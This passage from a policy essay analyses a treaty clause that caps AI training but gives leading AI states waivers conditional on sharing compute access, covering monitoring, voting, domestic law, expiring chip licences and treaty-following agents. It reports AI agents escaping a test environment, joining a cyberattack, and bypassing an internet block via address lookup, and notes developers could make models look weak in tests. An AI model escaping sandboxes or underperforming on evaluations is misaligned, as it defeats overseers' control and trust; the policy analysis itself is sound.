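Recent offers of access have been vague or easy to withdraw. The declaration from India's AI summit in February 2026, as published by the Council of the EU, mentions a "voluntary and non-binding" charter to promote access to basic AI resources. Fortune (2026) judged the summit "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". In June, G7 leaders discussed letting a few "trusted partners" use leading American models, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The G7 Research Group reports that President Macron, the host, expected progress within weeks, but this was a forecast rather than a commitment.

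The European Union received a more specific offer in early June. After weeks of negotiation, the American developer Anthropic offered it access to Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities could help defenders find flaws in their own systems. On 12 June the US government barred non-US nationals from using Mythos 5 and another model, Fable 5, and the EU lost its access. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. An inspector who checked on only one day that month could have found the offer either open or withdrawn.

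The US government asked American developers not to show new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, but had dropped the request by October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

None of these offers appears to have carried a penalty. They also show that a developer's promise is not enough, because the developer's government can overrule that promise. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was also choosing which companies could use new models. An access duty should therefore bind the state, so that it cannot excuse a missed deadline by citing its own export order or a developer's refusal.

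### A waiver from a common cap

The treaty could set the same training cap for every party and give each leading AI state a waiver for its developers. From the access deadline, the waiver would run for three months at a time. Monitors would count what the state had delivered, and if it was enough, the waiver would renew without a vote. If it fell short, the waiver would lapse after sixty days unless a council voted to keep it.

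The cap would already be law, as the suspended sanctions on Yugoslavia were, so nobody would have to invent a penalty during a dispute. A state that met its commitments would never depend on a vote to extend its relief, as Yugoslavia did.

The waiver would also make a low cap easier for leading AI states to accept, since the cap would not restrict their developers while the access continued. A low cap would disadvantage the excluded states from the first day, so they would need to be confident that the access would be delivered.

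Each leading AI state should have its own waiver and owe its own share of the access. Under a joint waiver, Chinese developers could lose their exemption because the United States failed to deliver its share, and each government could wait for the other to deliver first. But separate waivers would give the two countries a reason to vote against each other, since each would gain if only the other's developers came under the cap. This would make the penalty more credible but the treaty harder to sign.

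### What would count as delivery

Finke wants the conditions for relaxing a cap to be both accurate and verifiable, and notes that the two often conflict. The same conflict arises in measuring access. Monitors can count chips but not know-how, which may be what excluded states need most. Chips are of little use to a country that cannot run good models on them.

A workable compromise would be to count computing power that named universities, companies and public agencies can use, provided the leading developers' current public models are available on it. Scher and colleagues measure computing power in "H100-equivalents", each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, and an access clause could use the same unit. Monitors would run test jobs through the recipients' own accounts. If an export order blocked the account, or a local bank could not send the payment, the job would fail and the capacity would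 not count.

The count should be an average over ninety days, with a pass mark of perhaps 90 per cent. If service were interrupted for 18 days, as long as the American restrictions of June 2026, the average would be 80 per cent even with perfect service on the other days, and the state would fail. With a nine-day outage, the average could still reach 90 per cent and the state would just pass.

Recipients could obstruct delivery too, as the E3 accused Iran of doing with INSTEX, so capacity that a recipient refused without good reason should count as delivered. If monitors found that an excluded state had broken its limits, the leading state could withhold that state's share, and the leading state's target would fall by the same amount. An accusation by the leading state would not be enough. Requiring a finding from monitors would avoid much of the argument about who broke the deal first.

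Governments would also want to hold back models they considered too dangerous to share. The treaty could let a state withhold a particular model on security grounds if it still supplied all the computing power, along with the best model it was willing to share. But if the state could suspend all access whenever it judged that security required this, withholding access would never count as missing the deadline.

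### Notice, time to cure and the vote

The monitors' published count could serve as the notice, so excluded states would not have to accuse a government whose help they still wanted. If the monitors published nothing within ten days of the due date, any excluded state could send the notice instead. The treaty should make this notice valid even if the sender faces accusations of its own, because the monitors would already be dealing with those separately.

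Within a thirty-day cure period, a state could cancel an export order or repair a payment system, but it could not build a data centre, since Finke puts the fastest at about four months. A state short of chips could still cure the shortfall by moving capacity away from its developers' paying customers, and the expense of doing so would give it a reason to start building early.

To stop a state from briefly restoring access after every notice and then cutting it again, the clause might require it to meet the pass mark throughout the last ten of the thirty days. A second shortfall within a year could go to a vote without another chance to cure.

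The vote would take place on day 60, and keeping the waiver would require the votes of nine of the council's fifteen members. No member would have a veto, so any seven could end the waiver by voting against it, abstaining or staying away. The distribution of seats would therefore be one of the hardest parts to negotiate. If leading AI states and their close allies held six seats, excluded states six and other countries three, the leading side would need the votes of all three other countries to keep the waiver, and the excluded states could end it if just one of those three abstained.

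The treaty should not also set a quorum. The companion draft requires two-thirds of its council, or ten members, to be present. Under the same rule here, the six excluded states could block any vote by staying away, since only nine members would be present. The waiver would then lapse even if all nine wanted to keep it, though their votes would be enough without a quorum.

Leading AI states might offer undecided members extra access in exchange for their votes. A secret ballot would make such deals less reliable, because those states could not check how a member had voted, but it would also let members avoid defending their decisions in public.

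The council should be able to excuse a shortfall, because some delays would be nobody's fault. To stop it from excusing everything, the treaty could limit it to one six-month extension per shortfall. The council should not be able to put off the deadline indefinitely, the way the parties to the Iran deal did in 2020.

### Training, capability or release

The lapse of the waiver has to burden leading developers. Scher and colleagues chose a training cap because computing power is easy to define and measure. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

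The effect of losing a waiver would depend on the level of the cap. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two near-frontier models of 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations to train, according to Scher and colleagues. If the cap were 10^26 operations, a developer using similar amounts of compute could lose its waiver and continue training much as before.

A fixed cap also becomes less strict as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations in January 2027 would need about 4 × 10^24, or 1/27 as many, by January 2030. A cap agreed in 2027 would have to fall every year to remain as strict, and faster still if progress sped up. A cap that started at 10^24 would leave more margin.

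Even a low cap on training might have little effect at first, because a developer could keep selling its existing models and improve them with further training. Scher and colleagues therefore add a separate limit of 10^23 operations for work on existing models.

Limits on measured capability would be closer to what governments care about. Finke suggests that a treaty could restrict AI systems that can copy themselves, do a large share of today's intellectual work or carry out serious cyberattacks. But Finke notes that nobody has yet defined capability levels that withstand deliberate evasion. A developer about to lose its waiver would have a strong reason to make its model look weak in tests.

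A single score, such as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would be simpler to write into a treaty. But it would not directly measure whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, and the score would depend on which text the monitors chose.

Outsiders can see whether a developer is obeying limits on release. These limits can also take effect quickly, as when Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users the day after the American order of 12 June. Unlike a training cap, they would affect models that developers had already trained but not yet sold. Other countries could help by keeping a forbidden model out of their markets. *Treaty-Following AI* raises the related idea that "middle powers" could make access to their markets conditional.

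The main weakness of a release limit is that a developer could keep using its best unreleased models for its own research, so its lead might keep growing while its customers waited. A ban on existing services would also hurt people uninvolved in the dispute, including users in the excluded states.

The best choice is probably to freeze new releases first and restrict training later. The common rule would forbid every party from training or releasing a model above a low cap, such as 10^24 operations, without a waiver. When a waiver lapsed, the state's developers could keep selling models released before the notice but could not release new ones above the cap. An update would count as a new model if its further training took more than 10^23 operations. If the shortfall lasted another six months, the ban on training would also apply.

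A release freeze is also easy to undo. Once access resumed, a developer could put a finished model on sale the same day, whereas a halted training programme would take time to restart. To discourage developers from rushing out models during the sixty days, the freeze should require them, if the waiver lapses, to withdraw any model released after the notice.

### How the restriction would end

The waiver should return without a vote once monitors have found that delivery was sufficient for thirty consecutive days. Iran had no such way to end its sanctions after they returned. A leading AI state would be more willing to accept a penalty that it could end by keeping its promise.

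The treaty would also need a provision for a shortfall that continued indefinitely. After a year, it could release the excluded states from their own limits. Because this would reduce safety, it should be a last resort, available only after the release freeze and the ban on training had both failed.

### A hypothetical case

The figures in this example are invented. One leading AI state has promised the excluded states 100,000 H100-equivalents of usable computing power by 1 January 2030. The pass mark is 90,000. The monitors publish their ninety-day average on that day. The council's seats are divided six, six and three, as described above.

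| Date | Full delivery | 60 per cent delivery | Disputed count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January (day 0) | Monitors count 100,000 and the waiver continues | Monitors count 60,000, which serves as notice | Monitors count 60,000, but the state claims 92,000 |
| 31 January (day 30) | No action | Time to cure ends at 75,000 | Time to cure ends while a review panel checks the count |
| 15 February (day 45) | No action | No action | The panel's ruling is due |
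| 2 March (day 60) | No action | The council votes | The council votes only if the panel finds fewer than 90,000 |

With full delivery, nobody sends a notice and the council has nothing to decide. The monitors count again on 1 April. If the government had blocked access for 18 days in February, the average would be 80,000 and a thirty-day cure period would start. The state would probably be safe, because it had already restored the service and could easily meet the pass mark at the end of that period. If it blocked access again that year, it would face a vote.

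With 60 per cent delivery, the state needs another 30,000 units running by about 21 January to pass the ten-day test. Suppose it moves 15,000 from commercial customers and blames a chip shortage for not supplying the rest. On 2 March its own side and two of the three other countries vote to keep the waiver. That makes eight votes, one too few. Even if the third country abstains and only the six excluded states vote against, the waiver lapses by eight votes to six. Leading AI states would probably call this unfair. The excluded states could reply that they had kept their side of the bargain for years.

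If the state then meets the pass mark from 1 April, its waiver returns on 1 May. If it had instead announced its withdrawal on 1 January, with a four-month notice period, it would also be free on 1 May, after only sixty days under the freeze. With a twelve-month notice period, the freeze would last about ten months, so the state could end it much sooner by delivering the missing capacity.

A drafter could set a smaller penalty for partial delivery, as the ITU's rules for satellites do, but cutting the permitted training operations in proportion to the shortfall would achieve little. If a state delivered 60 per cent and its developers could use only 60 per cent of their usual operations, a threefold yearly improvement in methods would make up the difference in less than six months. A release freeze is already proportionate in that it lasts only as long as the shortfall.

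In the disputed case, everyone agrees that 92,000 units are switched on. They disagree about 32,000 of these, which the monitors could not use because local banks could not pay for them. A panel of three experts, appointed before the deadline, repeats the test jobs. If the jobs run on at least 90,000 units, the notice lapses without a vote. If the banks still cannot pay, the panel confirms the count of 60,000 and the council votes on 2 March. The monitors' count also stands if the panel misses its own deadline.

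A finding of 89,000 would be more awkward, because the state would have failed by a trivial amount and the council would have good reason to excuse it. A state that refused to let the panel run its tests would be in a much worse position, because capacity that nobody can verify would count as undelivered.

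## Whether leading AI states and developers would be bound by it

All of this assumes that a leading AI state would rather deliver the access than lose its waiver. It might instead keep the promised computing power for its own developers, hope the restriction never took effect, and leave the treaty if it did. Even a government that meant to comply would need a way to make its companies obey.

### When stalling pays

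Let G be what a leading AI state gains by delaying access, L what it loses if the restriction applies, and p the chance that the restriction takes effect. A state that cares only about these gains and losses will deliver on time only if

p × L > G

Suppose delay is worth $120 billion to a state and the restriction would cost it $240 billion. The probability of incurring that cost, p, must then exceed 0.5 to deter stalling. At 0.6, the expected loss is $144 billion, so the state should deliver. If a legal dispute lowers p to 0.3, the expected loss falls to $72 billion and the state should stall, even though the clause is unchanged. At that probability, the restriction would have to cost more than $400 billion to deter stalling.

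The restriction takes effect only if the monitors report the shortfall, the council lets the waiver lapse, and the government enforces the lapse against its own companies. If the chances of these steps are 90, 80 and 70 per cent, the chance that all three happen, p, is just over 0.5. If a developer's lawsuit cut the third chance to 42 per cent, p would be about 0.3. Good drafting can raise the first two chances, but the third depends mostly on politics and law inside the leading state.

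A harsher restriction may not be a better deterrent. Finke estimates that the United States is about seven months ahead of China in AI, so a ten-month ban on training that applied only to American developers could erase that lead. L would then be very large, but it would be hard to believe that an American president would enforce the ban. An L of 150 with a 90 per cent chance of enforcement deters more than an L of 500 with a 20 per cent chance.

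The gain and the loss may also fall on different people. When the US government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, Anthropic lost the use of its product. A restriction would likewise hurt developers first. It would affect their government later, through taxes, investment and lobbying, and the government might think the strategic benefit of withholding access was worth the loss.

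The state could also stall briefly under the clause described above. Suppose the 120 and the 240 each cover ten months, so that the state gains 12 from a month of delay and loses 24 from a month of restriction. It could withhold everything until the vote on day 60, gaining 24, and then deliver in full. Its waiver would return after thirty days, so it would lose at most 24 from the restriction, and stalling would be worthwhile if there were any doubt that the waiver would lapse. If the treaty required sixty days of full delivery before the waiver returned, the loss would double to 48, and stalling would again be worthwhile only if p were below 0.5.

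### Leaving or renegotiating

Because a state can leave the treaty, it never has to lose more than it would by leaving. Suppose it gives notice on the day its waiver lapses. With a four-month notice period, it spends four months under the restriction and loses 96, which is less than the 120 it gained by stalling. It would therefore stall even if it were certain to lose the waiver, unless it also lost more than 24 in trade and reputation by leaving. With a twelve-month notice period, it would lose 288 by leaving but only 240 by staying. It would therefore stay, and the right to leave would no longer weaken the clause.

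Finke expects reputation to be the main reason great powers would keep an agreement that nobody can physically enforce. But Finke adds that a good reputation is especially valuable if states with and without advanced AI continue to gain from trading with each other, which is uncertain. If AI let a leading state produce most of what it now imports, the disapproval of the excluded states would do it little harm.

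The drafters could leave out the right to withdraw. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party normally cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause. Finke warns, however, that a state with too little freedom to leave becomes more likely to break the treaty. A state could also plead a fundamental change of circumstances, which the Convention accepts as grounds for withdrawal in narrow cases. Finke finds such changes hard to predict, but a likely example is a country outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance of overtaking its members. A legal bar on leaving also does not stop a determined state. The UN does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but North Korea has built nuclear weapons anyway.

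The excluded states might also call off the restriction. Suppose that on day 50 the leading state offers them full access, nine months late, if they vote to keep its waiver. They might well accept, because the restriction would bring them no chips or models. The leading state can foresee this, and if it thinks such a deal is as likely as not, p falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The EU twice postponed its own countermeasures to preserve a deal with the United States, and Antigua never used its right to suspend American copyrights.

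| Case | p | L | p × L | Best choice if G is 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement is likely | 0.6 | 240 | 144 | Deliver |
| A legal dispute, or an even chance of a late deal | 0.3 | 240 | 72 | Stall |
| Restriction certain, four months' notice to leave | 1 | 96 | 96 | Stall |
| Enforcement is likely, twelve months' notice to leave | 0.6 | 240 | 144 | Deliver |

The excluded states have a reason to refuse a late deal, because a state that gets away with one missed deadline will probably miss the next. But governments that need computing power now may not wait for that distant benefit. To give them a more immediate reason to refuse, the treaty could have the leading AI states pay a bond into a fund before they accepted any limits, as satellite operators do for the FCC. The excluded states would receive part of the bond for each month that a waiver stayed lapsed. The payments would have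 to be worth less than the access, or the recipients might obstruct delivery to collect the money.

### Why domestic law has to come first

A treaty binds the states that join it, and OpenAI and Anthropic would not be parties, so a government would need a domestic law to enforce the restriction on developers. If it waited until its waiver lapsed to ask its legislature for one, its developers could go on releasing models for months. The law would therefore have to be in force before the excluded states accepted their limits.

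The United States has no such law. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reported that AI legislation there had largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. A commenter on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, argues that no American statute explicitly mentions training runs or limits on capability. The president would probably have to rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act or on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence. A blog comment is weak authority, but the Supreme Court gave reason for similar caution in February 2026, when it held that the emergency powers law did not authorise peacetime tariffs. A ban on releasing AI models would be at least as novel a use of that law.

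The laws now under discussion would not fill the gap either. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), outlines principles for AI legislation. One of them would let the government block training or releases that present an unacceptable risk to the public (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A lapsed waiver does not make a model riskier, so a regulator could not use this power to punish a missed delivery. The think tank IFP notes that over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. That request was about the speed of research, not access for other countries.

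An implementing law would have to connect the two. It could require a licence for every model above the cap and make each licence valid only while the state's waiver was in force. The regulator would announce the lapse but, unlike the FCC in Amazon's case, could not excuse it.

Developers would probably sue, and a judge might suspend the restriction until the case ended. A developer that had been willing to supply the access would have a sympathetic case, because it would be losing its licence through its government's fault. The law could compensate such a developer from public funds, which would also move some of the loss onto the government that made the decision. A legislature could still repeal the whole scheme, and American courts apply a later statute even when it conflicts with an earlier treaty.

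China's government could probably restrict its developers faster and with less risk of a lawsuit. Outsiders would find it harder to tell whether it had done so, since there might be no public licence or court record.

### Chip licences that expire

The treaty could depend less on domestic law if the restriction were built into the hardware. An AI chip could contain a secure component that lets the chip run normally only with a valid digital licence. Several parties would have to sign each renewal, and if too few signed, the licence would expire and the chip would stop or slow down. Finke mentions a version in which the parties to an agreement hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so any one of them can halt another's AI development by withholding its key.

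Suppose that licences last three months, like the waiver, and that five bodies can sign renewals: the two leading AI states, the monitors, and two bodies that the excluded states choose. If renewal needs all five signatures, any one body can shut down a data centre over an unrelated quarrel by refusing to sign. Requiring three signatures would probably be better, because the two leading states could not renew a licence by themselves, and the excluded states could not block one unless the monitors or a leading state joined them.

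Leaving the treaty would no longer be an easy way for a leading state to escape the restrictions, because its chips would still need signatures. Nor could the state escape them by ignoring an order or repealing a law. It would have to break into its own chips or replace them.

But the technology is not ready. Scher and colleagues propose that their coalition develop tamper-resistant mechanisms for chips and rely on inspectors with continuous physical access until those mechanisms are ready. Finke hopes for such infrastructure but assumes it will not exist. Even then, chips already in use would need inspectors unless engineers could add the licence check to them. A state that has the chips in its own buildings also has plenty of time and skilled people to attack the secure component.

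The power to switch off another country's computers would be dangerous. A thief who stole enough keys, or a government that withheld them during a war, could stop data centres that hospitals and banks use. The leading states would therefore probably insist on an emergency override, but if they controlled it themselves, they could use it to escape the restrictions.

Licences of this kind would also suit a ban on training better than a freeze on releases. A chip that stops working can neither train a new model nor serve an old one to customers, so freezing only new releases would require the chip to identify which model it was running. Scher and colleagues would begin with the simpler task of distinguishing training from the use of existing models.

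### AI agents that refuse to break the treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that developers build AI agents that generally follow their users' instructions but refuse any action that would violate a particular treaty. It argues that states could use such agents to make self-enforcing commitments, and gives limits on very rapid automated AI research as an example of what a treaty might cover.

In a reversed snapback, this could work when a developer uses AI to build AI. Once the waiver had lapsed, an agent would refuse to start a training run above the cap or to publish a new model. A developer that had handed more of its research to agents would find it harder to carry on without them.

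The idea is less mature than chip licensing. The article presents it as conditional on technical and legal feasibility. It also focuses on agents that states deploy and sets aside those of private companies, which are the ones that matter here. Some of the components exist, since developers already train models to follow written principles. Scale AI has marketed a military model, Defense Llama, as trained on the rules of humanitarian law.

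An agent would also need to know whether the treaty forbade an action, which can itself be in dispute. In October 2025, an agent instructed to obey the Security Council would have had to decide whether the sanctions on Iran had returned or ended for good. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that agents could apply the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation or defer to a special tribunal. For a reversed snapback, it would be safer to have agents check a public register kept by the monitors than to let them interpret the clause themselves.

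A developer that wanted to cheat could retrain the agent, use a different one, or have its engineers start the training run by hand. Monitors would still need access to the developer's systems to check which agents it was using. A developer also cannot yet promise that its agents will obey a treaty if it cannot reliably keep them inside a test environment. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that thousands of OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment in July 2026, and that hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

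### The developers' own pauses in 2026

Those incidents led to some of the best evidence that a leading developer can stop training at short notice. OpenAI said it paused training for two weeks from late July. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported in August that the pause was still to come and would cover only some training, but the company's words, "we temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", fit Kahn's dates better. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason for the pause besides the attack: early evidence that its coming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

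On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past its restrictions. While working on a search task without internet access, it found it could reach a public chatbot through the service that looks up web addresses. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models altogether. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

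Anthropic, by contrast, postponed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model from November to January. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and said it would last longer if safety work had not progressed enough by January. No incident had prompted it, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic had first sold shares to the public that month, and they rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Other news may have caused the rise, but the delay evidently did not make investors panic.

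So a short halt is technically possible and need not ruin a company. But the pauses are much weaker evidence that developers would accept a restriction from outside, because each company chose what to stop, when to stop and when to start again. OpenAI also had a recent, embarrassing failure to fix. A reversed snapback could last for months, and it would begin when a government missed a deadline, whether or not the developer saw any danger.

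The pauses were also hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). When StanislavKrym (2026) shared Anthropic's announcement on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one model and be using its chips for the next stage. Another thought that an employee would expose a fake pause. Monitors enforcing a treaty could not rely on employees to do so and would need to see how developers were using their chips at the time.

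Even a real delay may achieve little. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project modelled Anthropic's six-week delay and found that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which they considered a slight underestimate. The effect was small because Anthropic's other research continued. They expected a larger effect if developers always waited between finishing a model and using it for AI research. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. These figures are uncertain and depend on the group's model of AI progress.

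Amodei called the same six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both judgements can be right, since six weeks may determine which company leads without much affecting how soon dangerous AI arrives. A restriction could therefore hurt a developer enough to deter stalling but do little for safety.

A release freeze would still let developers do research with unreleased models, and on Lifland's estimates that research matters more than the date of one training run. The clause could forbid developers from using any new model above the cap for AI research while the waiver was lapsed, but this would be much harder for monitors to check than a public release.

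### Whether the clause would make AI safer

The best argument for a cap with waivers is that the danger of models trained with more than 10^24 operations depends on how many developers there are and how carefully they work. A handful of closely monitored companies might be an acceptable risk where a hundred unmonitored ones would not. This responds to the objection that if such models are dangerous, nobody should have a waiver, and if they are not, there is little reason to stop the excluded states from training them.

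The incidents at OpenAI weaken this reply because OpenAI is one of the most experienced developers in the world. Scher and colleagues would reject the reply altogether, since they think the only acceptable course is to prevent the creation of AI far more capable than humans until the catastrophic risks are under control. The reply works only if the waiver also depends on safety standards and a second, higher cap applies to everyone without exception. Otherwise, a leading state could regain permission to build dangerous models by delivering computing power, even though this wouldn't make the models safer.

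Delivering the chips could spread danger. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. A training run using 40 per cent of that capacity on the 100,000 chips in the hypothetical case would reach the cap of 10^24 operations in about seven hours. Sixteen chips, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites, would take about five years. The thirty-day cure period makes the problem worse, because a government in a hurry might skip checks on who would use the chips.

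These risks are manageable if the chips stay in monitored data centres and recipients use the leading models through an online service, without receiving copies. The excluded states' own limits on training would still apply, and the treaty could require security checks on recipients before the access deadline. Someone could still use a strong model to plan a cyberattack, so the clause would let a state withhold a particular model. Some safety researchers also see benefits in wider access. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an AI Futures Project plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, which combines slower research with spreading power across more companies and countries.

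The hardest objection is that developers in countries that are not bound could catch up. If only the American waiver lapsed, Chinese developers could continue under their own waiver. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries, without global enforcement, might hold for a couple of years before someone else caught up. Amodei considers a pause undesirable partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

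The best reply is that the leading state controls how long the restriction lasts. If it started building a data centre on the day it missed the deadline and finished in four months, the fastest time Finke cites, its waiver could return a month later. The restriction would begin on day 60, so its developers would lose about three months of releases but could continue training throughout. With a seven-month lead, they would probably still be ahead. A state that chose to stay in breach for a year would lose much more, but it could have avoided that by keeping its promise.

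This does not help if a country outside the treaty is already close behind. The treaty could suspend the restriction when the monitors found that such a country was about to train a model above the cap. The leading state should lose this protection if it sold that country the chips.
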